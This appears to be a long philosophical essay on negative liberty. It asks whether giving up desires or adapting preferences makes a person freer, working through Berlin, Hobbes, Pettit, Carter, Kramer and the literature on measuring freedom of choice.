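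Neither outcome of this dispute supports the retreat. If the employer's refusal restricts the man's freedom, it still does so after he stops wanting the job. If it doesn't, he was already free, and giving up the want makes him no freer. Parent had his own reason for rejecting the 1958 wording. According to Mises Daily, he pointed out that people often do things they don't truly want to do. If liberty were the area within which a man can do what he wants, forcibly preventing him from doing something he dislikes would not reduce it. A man who dreads the dentist would lose no liberty if someone locked him in on the morning of his appointment. Rothbard thinks Berlin could escape this by using "want" for whatever a person has freely chosen to do. That would solve the problem of the dentist, but not that of the resident who has chosen to stay at home because of the curfew.

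### Hegel and Arendt on inner freedom

Hegel had criticised Stoic freedom a century and a half earlier, on grounds that did not depend on how many options a person has. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he discusses Stoicism directly after his account of a master and a slave, and says the Stoic aims to be free whether on the throne or in chains. Hegel thought this was an advance, because thinking for oneself is part of freedom. But he argued that a Stoic who is indifferent to everything outside his own thinking has only the concept of freedom, not the living reality. Such a Stoic can say what is good only in general terms such as wisdom and virtue, which Hegel found uplifting at first but soon tedious.

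Much of Epictetus's advice supports Hegel's point that thought alone cannot tell the Stoic what to do. Epictetus gave specific advice about dinner parties, lawsuits and how to treat a bad brother, but much of it tells people to do what befits a brother, a father or a senator, and they have these roles only because they live among other people. Like Berlin, Hegel connected the doctrine with bad times, and said that it could arise only in an age of universal fear and bondage.

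Hannah Arendt argued in "What Is Freedom?", an essay in *Between Past and Future* (1961), that people would know nothing of inner freedom if they had not first experienced freedom as something tangible in the world. When they lost their place in that world, they moved the experience inside themselves. Epictetus, for example, learned to rule himself as a master rules a household. She concluded that this inner freedom has no outward manifestation and is therefore irrelevant to politics. The historical claim doesn't prove that inner freedom is inferior, since people might learn what freedom is from public life and later discover a better kind. Her stronger reason is that she thought people are free only while they act, and that they can't act without the company of others, which someone who retreats to the citadel gives up.

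Arendt's view also conflicts with Berlin's. He wrote in 1969 that a man who could go through open doors but prefers to sit still and vegetate is no less free for it. If the council repealed the curfew and the whole town stayed at home out of habit, Berlin would say the residents had become freer that evening, while Arendt would say they were not free until some of them went out and did something together.

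## Is a person free if only the options they do not want are closed?

Berlin's corrected definition counts closed doors even when a person has no wish to go through them. Three centuries earlier, Thomas Hobbes had argued that such doors take away nobody's liberty, in a dispute about free will with John Bramhall, the Bishop of Derry. According to Gonville & Caius College's *Philosophy in exile*, both men were royalist exiles from the English Civil War, and they debated in 1645 at the Paris house of William Cavendish, later Duke of Newcastle. Each then sent Cavendish his views in writing. In Hobbes and Bramhall's *The questions concerning liberty, necessity, and chance* (1656), Hobbes printed the bishop's objections and answered them one by one.

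### The locked tennis court

Hobbes defined a free agent as someone who has not finished deliberating, and liberty as the absence of external impediments to action. Bramhall thought these definitions conflicted. A man may be wondering whether to play tennis while the door of the court is "fast locked against him". He is free by the first definition, because he is still deliberating, but not by the second, because the locked door impedes him.

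Hobbes replied to the bishop in *The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury* that an impediment is "an opposition to endeavour", so nothing can impede a man who is not trying to do anything. The door does not impede him until he has "a will to play", which he lacks until he has finished deliberating. If he decides against tennis, the door never impeded him. Philip Pettit calls this view freedom as non-frustration. It holds that a person is free if nobody blocks the option she actually prefers.

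Hobbes needed this account of impediments because he believed that outside causes determine everything people do. Bramhall objected that a cause which determines a man not to act must impede him, so nobody would be free to do anything except what he actually does. Hobbes answered that causes that "take away endeavour" are not impediments, since they leave no effort to oppose. But Berlin's tyrant also takes away endeavour, by conditioning his subjects until they lose their old wishes, so Hobbes was committed to the conclusion that Berlin later treated as absurd.

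Hobbes seems right that nobody has "hindered" a man who never went near the tennis court, but the man may still have been unfree to play. John Locke described a similar case in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Somebody carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to talk to, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke thought that the man stays willingly but is not at liberty to leave. If Locke is right, Hobbes showed only that the man who decides against tennis does as he wishes, which Bramhall did not need to deny.

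### Pettit's adaptation argument

Pettit reconstructed Berlin's argument against non-frustration in "The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference" (2011). It has six steps:

1. Suppose that a person is free in a choice between A and B as long as nobody interferes with whichever of them she actually prefers.
2. If someone is disposed to block B but not A, and she prefers B, then she is not free.
3. If she prefers A, and the obstructor is exactly as before, then she is free.
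4. So if she knows the situation, she can make herself free by coming to prefer A, without restraining the obstructor in any way.
5. But nobody can make herself free merely by accommodating someone who is disposed to obstruct her.
6. So the supposition is false.

Steps 2 and 3 only apply the definition. Step 4 adds that people can sometimes change what they prefer, which Epictetus would readily have accepted. So anyone who wants to keep the definition has to reject step 5.

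Danaher (2013), in *Freedom*, illustrates the absurdity with a prisoner who adapts his preferences to match the warden's. Most people will agree that this prisoner has not freed himself, but a Stoic may not, so it would help to support step 5 with a reason as well. One reason is that the obstructor still decides what the person does, even though he no longer has to stop her. She does A because he blocks B, and if he had blocked A, she would have trained herself to prefer B.

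This reason applies only to someone who has adapted. A prisoner who had always liked small rooms and his own company would not have changed his tastes to suit the warden. A defender of Hobbes could therefore revise the definition to count only preferences that the person did not form in response to the obstacle. Renunciation would then free nobody, but Hobbes's man would still be free if he simply disliked tennis. Suppose, though, that two prisoners both want to stay in their cells, one by temperament and the other because he has given up hope. The revised definition has the awkward consequence that only the second is unfree, even though the warden would stop either of them from leaving.

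Berlin had attributed the definition to Mill, but Mill gave it only in passing, when he was justifying the rescue of the man on the unsafe bridge. Elsewhere in *On Liberty*, Mill complains that people have bowed to custom for so long that they no longer think to want anything else. He would hardly have complained if he had thought that this made them free. Hobbes is a better target, because he stated the view as a definition and defended it against the case that seems to refute it. In *Leviathan* (1651) he again described a free man as one whom nothing hinders from doing what he has a will to do, within the limits of his strength and wit. But Hobbes was not always consistent either. In *De Cive* (1642) he wrote that a person has more liberty the more ways he can move, so that a prisoner in a large jail has more than a prisoner in a small one.

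### What if she had chosen the other option?

Like Berlin, Pettit concludes that a person is free in a choice only if nobody blocks any of its options, wanted or not. He calls this view freedom as non-interference. It adds a counterfactual condition, so when the curfew resident stays at home with a book, her freedom depends partly on what the police would have done if she had set off across town.

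The condition needs careful wording because of a difficulty named after Groucho Marx, who joked that he would not want to belong to any club that would have him as a member. Suppose a club has accepted him, so he does not want to join. To find out whether he is free to join, we should ask whether he would get in if he tried, given the club's actual attitude to him. If we asked instead whether he could get in if he wanted to, he would seem unfree to join a club that has already accepted him. This is because he would want to join only if the club had turned him down, and in that case he could not get in.

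The test also cannot look only at which doors are open now. Suppose a guard leaves a gate open but shuts it whenever anyone walks towards it. Nobody is free to go through, even while the gate is open. The test therefore has to hold fixed how other people are disposed to act and react, and vary only what the person tries to do.

### The case for Hobbes

A defender of non-frustration can grant that the contented slave is unfree to leave the estate, but argue that how free she is overall depends on which constraints matter. Most people live under hundreds of prohibitions that they never notice, such as rules against walking on runways or keeping wolves, and few would say that these make them much less free. On Hobbes's view, this is because a constraint matters when it keeps a person from something she wants, and none of the contented slave's constraints do.

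The usual reply is that she might come to want to leave, but people might come to want almost anything. If every possible desire counts equally, the ban on wolves restricts her as much as the ban on leaving. If desires count in proportion to how likely she is to have them, she becomes freer as she resigns herself to staying, which is the result Berlin wanted to avoid.

Berlin answered that some doors matter more than others in a person's life. The defender of Hobbes can ask who decides which ones matter. If the slave decides, the gate of the estate counts for little. If someone else decides, that person is judging her freedom by priorities she does not share, and Berlin had warned against people who claim to know what others really want. But he was warning about people who use that claim to justify coercion. Someone who says that the gate is important and should therefore be open does not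 force her to go through it.

Hobbes's view faces a more serious problem when the owner frees her. None of her desires were being frustrated before he gave up his power, so by this definition she is no freer afterward. If she wants to walk to the next town a week later and nobody stops her, she is still no freer than when she was a slave who never wanted to. A defender can say that emancipation made her freedom more secure, because her owner can no longer frustrate any new desire she forms. But if that security is part of being free, then her freedom also depends on options she does not want.

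### Minimising expected interference

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, in "Freedom from Fear" (2007), proposed something between counting only the preferred option and counting every option equally. They suggested that we should try to minimise the interference a person can expect. For a choice between A and B, this is

$$P(A)\,P(\text{Int if } A) + P(B)\,P(\text{Int if } B),$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that she chooses A and $P(\text{Int if } A)$ is the probability that someone interferes if she does.

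The formula is attractive because it weights an obstacle by how likely she is to run into it, so a remote danger counts for little. It also counts options she is not currently choosing, as long as there is some chance she will choose them.

But how likely she is to choose an option depends on what she wants. Suppose nobody blocks A, someone blocks B with probability 0.8, and she is equally likely to choose either. Her expected interference is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The table shows some ways to reduce it.

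| What changes | P(B) | P(Int if B) | Expected interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| The obstructor blocks B half as often | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| She seldom wants B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| She stops wanting B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The obstructor gives up | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

On this proposal, she gains more freedom by rarely wanting B than by persuading the obstructor to block it half as often. If she stops wanting B altogether, she gains as much as if he stopped blocking it. So the adaptation argument applies here just as it does to Hobbes's definition.

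A frightening enough threat has the same effect, even if she still wants B. If nobody dares to break the curfew, the police turn nobody back, so expected interference is zero. Goodin and Jackson could avoid this result by counting the threat itself as interference. They could not do the same for renunciation, because the prohibition that leads a resident to talk herself out of going out would still be in force if she had never minded it.

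We could avoid the problem by dropping the weights and looking only at how likely someone is to interfere with each option if she tries it. That probability stays at 0.8 for B whatever she wants. But we would no longer be measuring how much interference to expect, which was the point of the proposal. Expected interference may still be a good guide to how often the police will turn her back, but it does not measure what she is free to do.

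### Winning the obstructor's favour

Pettit does not think Berlin's own view is stable either. Suppose the curfew resident, instead of giving up her evenings out, makes friends with the police sergeant. She laughs at his jokes and asks after his children, and he tells his officers to let her pass. All ten of her options are open. By the same count of open options that distinguished repeal from renunciation, she is as free as if the council had repealed the curfew.

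Pettit calls this conclusion absurd too, and his ingratiation argument has the same structure as the adaptation argument. Suppose a person is free in a choice as long as nobody would interfere with any of the options. Then someone who is unfree because a powerful man is hostile to her can free herself by winning his favour, without reducing his power to interfere. Pettit thinks that if people cannot free themselves by accommodating an obstructor's decision to block an option, they cannot do it by accommodating his power to block it either.

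Danaher reports an example that Pettit takes from Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, about wives who needed their husbands' permission and relied on charm to get it. A charming wife with an indulgent husband might do whatever she liked, but only because he allowed it. Pettit concludes that a person is free in a choice only if its options are open and nobody has unchecked power to block them. The second condition, called non-domination, is the central idea of the republican theory of freedom, which is unrelated to the American party.

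Danaher finds the ingratiation argument less compelling than the adaptation argument, with good reason. Giving up her evenings out does not change whether the police would stop the resident, but charming the sergeant does. People ordinarily remove obstacles by changing what others will do, and Berlin included persuasion among the ways of removing them. Pettit himself accepts that a person can gain an option by being pleasant, for example by persuading a friend to let her join a hike. So someone can consistently hold that charm makes the resident freer and renunciation does not, even if she ought not to have needed charm.

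On Pettit's account, non-domination also differs from non-interference because some interference leaves people free. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, retells Pettit's example of a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. When the man asks for a drink that evening, the friend refuses. Pettit says this refusal does not make the man unfree, because the friend is following the man's own orders. Pettit thinks a government can likewise restrict its citizens without making them unfree, provided they control how it does so.

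### Combinations of actions

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a form of non-interference, deny that it has the consequence Pettit finds absurd. Kramer (2010) holds that a person is free to do something if and only if she can do it, and he separates unfreedoms from "mere inabilities", which are natural limits that nobody else has caused. Neither test depends on what the person wants. To judge how free someone is overall, Carter and Kramer also look at which actions she can perform together or one after another, not just at each action separately.

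In Kramer's example, as Moen describes it, "Barry the large Bully" stops Ernest from eating a russet apple, but will let him eat it later if he spends some time currying favour. Kramer says that this grovelling gains Ernest no new freedom, because he was free from the start to grovel and then eat the apple. Barry has taken away the freedom to eat the apple without grovelling. That is one of the four combinations of grovelling or not and eating or not, and Ernest still has the other three.

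By this method, the resident's friendship with the sergeant probably leaves her less free than repeal would. She can go to choir practice or write to the newspaper about police corruption, but probably not both, whereas after repeal she could do both. Counting her options one at a time missed this difference because all ten were open in either case. The method also deals with threats. If the penalty for breaking the curfew is a month in prison, she may be free to slip out and sing once, but not to sing and then spend the following month at home.

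Carter and Kramer also take account of probability, but differently from Goodin and Jackson. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain that the probability Carter and Kramer use is conditional on the person's attempting the action, so it does not fall when she loses interest in it. A kindly slave owner may change his mind, or a harsher one may replace him, so his slave is more likely to meet interference than someone with no owner. She is therefore less free even while he leaves her alone.

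Jonah Goldwater argues more directly that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve actual interference. He thinks government regulation also interferes with people but can protect them from greater interference. If he is right, the liberal can explain why some laws increase freedom without saying, as Pettit does, that interference citizens control does not make them unfree.

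One disagreement remains after these replies. Suppose a master has complete power over a slave but is almost certain never to use it, whatever she does. Republicans say she is unfree however unlikely he is to interfere. As Carter and Shnayderman report, liberals answer that the case is highly unrealistic, and that if it were real, she would not live with the insecurity and fear that make us want to call slaves unfree. I think the liberals are right that we should be wary of our reaction to such a strange case, because our convictions about slavery come from cases where owners could never be trusted like this. But fear may not be the only reason for those convictions. A law that makes one person another's property wrongs her even if he never gives her an order. Republicans describe that wrong as a loss of freedom, while liberals can describe it as a different kind of injustice.

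Neither view helps the resident who renounced her evenings out, since the police have the power to stop her and would use it.

### Can anyone achieve non-domination?

Critics of Pettit say that his view makes freedom impossible. However good a country's laws are, some group might one day seize the state and rule as it pleases. Carter and Shnayderman argue that if the mere possibility of unchecked interference makes people unfree, nobody is ever free to do anything. Kramer similarly argues that the chance of someone acquiring such power can be large or small but never zero.

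Carter and Shnayderman think the problem is even worse for freedom as independence, an ideal that Christian List and Laura Valentini proposed in 2016. List and Valentini agree with Pettit that a free person must be secure against possible as well as actual interference, but they count every constraint, including those that the law controls. They describe a slave whose master does not interfere. Carter and Shnayderman replace the pair with a man called Mark and his wife, who could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. Whether Mark gets his nap depends on her decision, just as the slave's actions depend on the master's. If the slave is unfree, Mark seems to be unfree too, along with everyone who eats in a restaurant or stands near the edge of a railway platform.

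Pettit has an answer to the case of Mark that List and Valentini gave up. He counts a power as dominating only if its holder can use it with impunity. The police would arrest Mark's wife, whereas the law would support the slave's master. That seems to be a real difference between the wife and the master, and it does not depend on which is more likely to use violence. Carter and Shnayderman reply that stabbing a man takes away his freedom whether or not the killer goes to prison. This is true of the stabbing, but Pettit can agree, because his claim about impunity concerns the power to interfere when nobody is using it.

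Impunity is also a matter of degree. Moen cites Keith Dowding's observation that people often get away with breaking the law, so if freedom required perfect enforcement, it would again be impossible. Pettit's "eyeball test" requires only that people have enough protection, by the standards of their society, to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett call this more modest position "moderate republicanism", which requires only that everyone knows that people are generally punished for uncontrolled interference.

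Moen argues that a republicanism this modest supports the same institutions as liberalism. Reliable legal rights would let people pass the eyeball test, but they also make it less likely that anyone will interfere with what people try to do, so a liberal like Carter has reason to want them too. To demand something different, a republican would have to insist on stronger protection, which means restricting everyone more and having citizens watch their officials more closely.

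Pettit and Lovett rely on such citizens when they argue that no group can take over the legal system while the public is ready to resist. But people may lose interest in politics, and Moen concludes that a state committed to this stronger protection would have to encourage them to care about it. He thinks this would conflict with Pettit's promise that the state will be neutral between ideas of a good life. The protection would also make each person's freedom depend on what her neighbours want, even though it does not depend on her own wants.

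## Can freedom be measured without counting what people want?

Berlin, Pettit, Carter and Kramer all hold that an option can matter to a person's freedom even if she does not want it. Their view is enough to show that the curfew resident becomes no freer when she stops wanting evenings out, but not how much freedom the curfew takes from her, or whether a town that forbids choir practice is less free than one that forbids keeping wolves. Anyone who leaves out people's actual desires needs another way to weigh each option.

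### Steiner's ratio

The simplest way is to count every option equally. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed this in *How Free* (1983), where he asks whether we are quite certain that a poor farmer in the Appalachians has more liberty than an inmate of a comfortable modern prison. He divides the number of actions a person is free to do, $F$, by that number plus the number she is unfree to do, $U$:

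$$\frac{F}{F+U}$$

In the curfew example the ratio is 7/10, and only repealing the curfew raises it. The contented slave gets the same low score as any other slave held under the same rules.

Steiner excludes desires from his account of freedom so strictly that he does not count threats as restrictions on it. A robber who demands your money or your life makes refusing much less attractive, but you are still physically able to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steiner thinks that anyone who counts the threat as an obstacle must be referring to what the victim wants. An awkward consequence is that a slave whose owner merely threatens to whip her for leaving is free to leave, although Carter would add that she is not free to both leave and avoid the whipping.

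Dividing by the total can also give odd results. If somebody invents an eleventh way to spend an evening and the council bans it the same day, the resident's ratio falls from 7/10 to 7/11, although she can still do everything she could the day before.

Deciding what counts as one option is also hard. The curfew example treats reading at home as a single activity. If the resident owns a hundred books and we count each of them separately, she has 106 open options out of 109, and the curfew seems to have taken away less than 3% of her freedom. We could make the curfew look much harsher by counting each song at choir practice separately. Berlin saw this problem and wrote in a footnote to his lecture that possibilities of action are not "discrete entities like apples".

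### Three axioms that lead to counting

Suppose we agree on what the options are. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), two economists, showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that counting is then surprisingly hard to avoid. They assumed three things about how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
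- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- If we add the same new option to two sets, the ranking of the two sets stays the same.

These axioms imply that one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more members, provided the ranking is consistent (if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C).

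Swapping options one at a time shows why. Reading alone ties with choir practice alone, because neither offers a choice. If we add cooking to both, {reading, cooking} ties with {choir, cooking}. Cooking alone also ties with the late film alone, so if we add choir practice to both, {choir, cooking} ties with {choir, film}. So {reading, cooking} ties with {choir, film}, although the two sets have no options in common. The same method shows that any two sets of equal size tie, and a larger set always beats a smaller one because an extra option breaks the tie.

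None of the axioms mentions what the person wants, so renunciation cannot affect the ranking. But the theorem does not refute Hobbes, who would reject the axiom that two options always offer more freedom than one. Hobbes would say that if the resident wants only to read, permission to sing removes no impediment. Pattanaik and Xu assumed that unwanted options add to freedom, a claim Berlin had to argue for.

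They did not think they had found the right measure of freedom either. They called counting a "naive principle" and noticed that it ignores how similar the options are. Michael Garnett, in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (2016), discusses their example of a traveller who can choose between a blue car and a train. She seems to have more freedom of choice than someone who can choose between a blue car and a red car. But the train alone ranks equal to the red car alone, and adding the blue car to both should leave them equal. The problem is the axiom that adding the same option to two sets does not change their ranking, because how much freedom the blue car adds depends on what is already there.

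### Traffic lights and religion

Counting options leaves out their importance as well as their similarity. In "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty" (1979), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. Londoners were free to worship, but only a minority did so in public, while traffic lights held up nearly everyone every day. Someone who only counted the acts each government prevented might conclude that Albania was freer. Taylor thought this absurd, because religion matters far more to people than crossing a junction without waiting.

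A defender of counting has a partial reply. A red light delays a driver for a minute and leaves open almost everything she might do afterwards. A ban on religion prevents many meetings, journeys and ceremonies over a lifetime, and the Albanian government also stopped people from leaving the country. If we count long sequences of actions, Albanians probably were much less free. But this reply works only if the ban prevents many actions. Banning one short prayer would prevent about as many actions as banning one nursery rhyme, and most people would still think the prayer was the greater loss.

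Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that counting options ignores how good they are. By counting, a person who has to choose among three things she finds terrible is as free as one who can choose among three things she finds excellent. Garnett quotes Sen as finding it "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences over the alternatives".

Sen's example is persuasive, but it may show only that the person with three excellent options is better placed with respect to liberty, not that she has more of it. Garnett distinguishes the two, because how well placed a person is depends on how valuable and varied her liberties are as well as on how much liberty she has. This distinction would let us accept Sen's example without making the amount of anyone's freedom depend on her tastes. But if the three terrible options and the three excellent ones offer equal amounts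 of freedom, we would need a reason to care about the amount.

### Berlin's own list

In the footnote about apples, Berlin wrote that the extent of a person's freedom seems to depend on how many possibilities are open to him, how easy or difficult each one is, and how far other people deliberately open or close them. He also included the value society puts on them, and how important they are "in my plan of life, given my character and circumstances".

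Importance in a plan of life sounds close to how much a person wants something. To see whether weighting activities by importance would again let a person become freer by giving up desires, suppose each activity the curfew resident wants has a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 1. At the start she wants five of the ten activities, and the curfew forbids three of those five.

| | Weight of open options | Weight of all options | Share open |
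|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| After renunciation | 11 | 14 | 79% |
| After she also takes to the five permitted pastimes | 21 | 24 | 88% |
| After repeal, with her original wants | 20 | 20 | 100% |

If we measure her freedom by the share, she gains a lot by renunciation alone. If we measure it by the total weight of her open options, she gains nothing by renunciation, but if she then learns to love the pastimes that used to bore her, she ends up with slightly more freedom than repeal would have given her. So Berlin's list can lead to the conclusion he wanted to avoid.

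But it leads there only if we change the weights partway through the comparison. Economists who compare incomes in two years usually value both at the same year's prices, so that they don't mistake a rise in prices for a rise in living standards. We can treat the resident the same way. The share of her options that are open, before and after renunciation alike, is 55% by her original weights and 79% by her later ones. Either way, renunciation makes her no freer, and repeal would raise the figure to 100%. Berlin can therefore say that importance matters without saying that she frees herself by changing what is important to her.

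This solves only part of the problem. The size of the loss still depends on the choice of weights. The curfew reduces her freedom by 45% under her original weights but by only 21% under the later ones. Her original weights may not be the right ones, since people do outgrow their plans, and a man of sixty would not want his freedom measured by what he cared about at ten. The contented slave may also never have had a plan of life in which the locked gate mattered.

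The value society puts on an option may not help her either, because a society that keeps slaves may well think a slave has no use for an open gate.

### Counting only some desires

In *Freedom and Desire* (1985), the American philosopher Richard Arneson called Berlin's treatment of this question an "intelligent vacillation" and defended a link between freedom and desire. The view is natural, since a law against singing seems to restrict a singer more than it restricts her tone-deaf neighbour. Garnett groups Arneson with those who combine the value of particular options with a measure of liberty that ignores that value.

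On a mixed measure of this kind, the contented slave is much less free than a woman nobody owns, because the measure gives the gate some weight even if the slave doesn't care about it. But if her desires help determine what an option is worth, she may still be freer than a discontented slave on the same estate. Berlin would deny this, with some reason. The same owner would stop both women at the same gate, so it seems more accurate to say that one of them minds her unfreedom less. Similarly, the law harms the singer more than her neighbour, but it forbids both to do the same thing.

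In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster proposed instead that a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that she is free to do and autonomously wants to do. By "autonomously" he meant, roughly, that her wants did not arise from a process she is unaware of and does not control. In the fable, the fox's dislike of grapes comes from frustration rather than a decision. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive, and he distinguished them from those produced by deliberate training of the Stoic or Buddhist kind.

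Elster can explain why a slave who drifts into contentment is not free. Her remaining wants count for little or nothing because captivity shaped them. A slave who trains herself as Epictetus advised is a harder case, because she changes her desires knowingly. Elster proposes counting the things that she can do and wants to do, so merely losing desires does not make her freer. But if she deliberately learns to enjoy life on the estate, she seems to become freer, just as the resident did when she took to the permitted pastimes.

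A slave who has always been content raises the same problem as the prisoner whose temperament inclines him to stay in his cell. Her wants are as autonomous as anyone's, so Elster's measure can give her the same score as a free woman who wants equally little but could leave if she chose.

### What a reasonable person might want

Economists have run into the same difficulty. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) examines how to measure freedom with no information about preferences, with a single preference ordering, and with several. With no information about preferences, we are back to counting options. With a single ordering, a set of options is as good as its best member. The contented slave's favourite life is already open to her, so by this measure opening the gate would add nothing to her freedom.

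Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans every university that teaches medicine, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If his freedom depends on whether he can have his favourite career, the ban made him less free by his old preferences but not by his new ones.

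Pattanaik and Xu tried to avoid this in a second paper, "On Preference and Freedom" (1998). They replaced the person's actual preferences with all the preferences a reasonable person in her position might have. An option counts if at least one of these preferences would make it the best in the set. On this view, being beaten to death adds nothing to anyone's freedom, because no reasonable person would choose it over the alternatives. Leaving the estate does count, even if the slave is content, because a reasonable person might well want to leave.

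Measuring freedom by reasonable preferences gives the answer Berlin wanted, and it also explains why trivial or horrible options matter less. But it is hard to say which preferences are reasonable. People will disagree about any general standard, and it may exclude the favourite options of those with unusual tastes. In a society that thinks it unreasonable for women to study, closing the universities to them would not count as reducing their freedom. Sen faces a similar question when he asks what people have reason to value, since somebody has to judge what the reasons are.

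Costella reports that Constanze Binder tries to derive reasonable preferences from the person's own values instead. One option ranks above another only if it ranks at least as high under every one of the person's values or identities, and any way of completing this partial ranking counts as reasonable. If the slave is a sister as well as a servant, and as a sister she would rather be in the next town, preferring to leave is reasonable for her. Costella objects that people would have to know how each option ranks under each of their values, and that an outsider would find this information very hard to collect.

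Costella's own solution needs less. She thinks that freedom is valuable partly because people express what they care about by rejecting alternatives. An unchosen option adds to this value if the person can compare it with her favourite, is not indifferent between the two, and does not think it worse in every respect that matters to her. Bob now prefers farming overall, but he probably still thinks that doctors help the sick. So medicine still counts, and the ban reduces the number of such options he has from two to one, even though he has changed his mind.

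The same reasoning works for a slave who has talked herself out of wanting to leave but still misses her sister. It fails if nothing she cares about gives her a reason to leave. Costella recognises such cases, and mentions a woman in a conservative society who thinks a miniskirt is worse in every way than a long dress. Costella treats these cases as a separate problem from adaptive preferences, and allows that such options might contribute to freedom in some other way.

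These cases are central to the inner citadel objection, though. If a tyrant closed a road, a student who had finished Epictetus's training would lose nothing of the kind that Costella measures, while a student halfway through would still lose something, because part of him would still see the point of travelling.

### Whatever she might come to want

In his 2006 article "What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire, Whatever We Might Desire", the British economist Robert Sugden contrasts Sen with Mill and argues that opportunity should be judged by whatever people might desire, whether or not the desire is reasonable. In his view, opportunity is valuable because it leaves room for people to develop in ways that nobody has predicted or would now approve of. The contented slave's possible wish to leave therefore counts, even if everyone she knows would think it foolish.

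If any desire counts, it is very hard to weight each option. Sugden accepted this. In a 2003 article that Garnett discusses at length, he argued that we cannot measure opportunity without first dividing up the options, and that any division relies on assumptions about what people normally want. The measure will therefore be biased against people with original ideas about how to live, the people Mill most wanted to protect.

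Even if Sugden is right, we can still compare some sets of options. The resident's open options after repeal include everything that was open before, plus three more. Whatever positive weights we give to the ten activities, the larger set has the greater total. We need to weigh options only when each set contains something the other lacks, as when one government bans a religion and another puts up traffic lights. The objection to renunciation does not depend on such weighing, because the person who renounces has the same open options before and after.

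This argument still assumes that every option has some weight, whereas Hobbes would give an option no weight unless the person wants it. So the lack of a complete measure does not weaken Berlin's case against the inner citadel, but having one would not prove his case either.

### Carter's physical measure

Carter is more hopeful about measurement. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he distinguishes a freedom's specific value, which depends on what it leaves a person free to do, from the value of freedom as such. He thinks freedom as such is valuable partly because we are often wrong about which options are worth having. The resident may be sure she will never want to sing again, but if she is mistaken, she will be glad to have the choir. So we need a measure that does not depend on her present opinions, and Carter proposes measuring the physical changes a person is able to make in the world.

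By this measure the contented slave is very unfree. Her owner keeps her from nearly every place on earth and from everything she could do there, and her attitude to these places makes no difference. We can reach this result without deciding how important it is to be able to leave.

Carter's measure works less well when important options are physically small. Whispering a forbidden prayer, for example, moves no more air than whispering a shopping list. Garnett describes a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers a wide choice of fonts on the marriage licence. The fonts give couples more things they can do, but they are a poor substitute for being able to marry the person one loves.

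Sugden also asked why we should measure change as a physicist would, rather than as a biologist or an artist might. Carter replied that his measure can be neutral between different ways of life even though his reasons for choosing it are liberal. Garnett thinks this is broadly right. If we value room for people to live in their own way, we already have some idea of what we want to measure, and we can argue about whether physical change captures it, though this falls well short of showing that it does.

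### Does variety matter more than number?

Carter hoped that his measure would also explain why similar options add little freedom. A shopper with one brand of washing powder can already wash her clothes, so a second brand mostly adds the freedom to take a different box off the shelf. Kramer pointed out that this conflicts with Carter's aim of counting combinations of actions, because washing one's clothes is then counted once with buying the first brand and again with buying the second. Carter conceded that his formula might be at fault.

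Garnett adds an example of a problem that a better formula would not fix. One restaurant offers fifty different kinds of wine, and another offers fifty merlots. A customer can make nearly the same physical changes at either restaurant, but the first offers a much more varied choice.

Variety seems desirable if we might be mistaken about what is worth having. Someone who wrongly thinks a blue car is the best way to travel is better protected against that mistake by having a train as an alternative than by having a red car. But judgments of variety depend on our interests. We think a poet and a baseball pitcher have very different careers because we classify careers by what people do, not by the first letter of the job title. Garnett concludes that a fair assessment should include variety, number and the value of particular liberties. Number is included because it depends least on anyone's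 view of which differences matter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, revised in June 2026, calls the diversity of options a particularly important line of research. It lists a 2025 article by Nicolas Côté that, according to its title, offers a measure of freedom that is both sensitive to diversity and free of values. If Côté has succeeded, Garnett was wrong to think that judgments of variety always depend on our interests.

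Gravel, Savaglio and Vannucci, in *On a diversity ranking of choice profiles* (2025), look at what people choose instead of what they could choose. They rank each person's choice by how many other people's choices it differs from, and add up the results. The total could be useful evidence about a society, but it would not show whether people are free. If the whole town stayed at home after the council repealed the curfew, their choices would be as uniform as if the police had kept them in.

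In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) take account of how much each person values having diverse options, and look for a compromise between negative and positive freedom. This may suit people who find having many options tiresome, but people can also resign themselves to monotony. If the contented slave has stopped caring about variety, her preferences give us no reason to offer her any, and the more weight we put on them, the less she seems to lose by being captive.

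Most people seem to share at least some of the instinct behind counting options. *Freedom counts* (2025) describes a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, who compared sets of options as spectators rather than reporting how free they felt. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake, and a large majority ranked the sets by rules based on size, although they differed about which rule. This is some evidence that counting options is close to what people mean by freedom. The survey doesn't show how options should be counted, or whether the spectators would have judged differently if told that somebody had given up wanting the missing options.

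In his doctoral thesis, *Measuring freedom, and its value*, Côté suggests that freedom is important partly because it helps us improve our preferences. If so, it is somewhat circular to use the contented slave's preferences to decide how much the locked gate matters, because she might have come to like the town if she had been able to go there.

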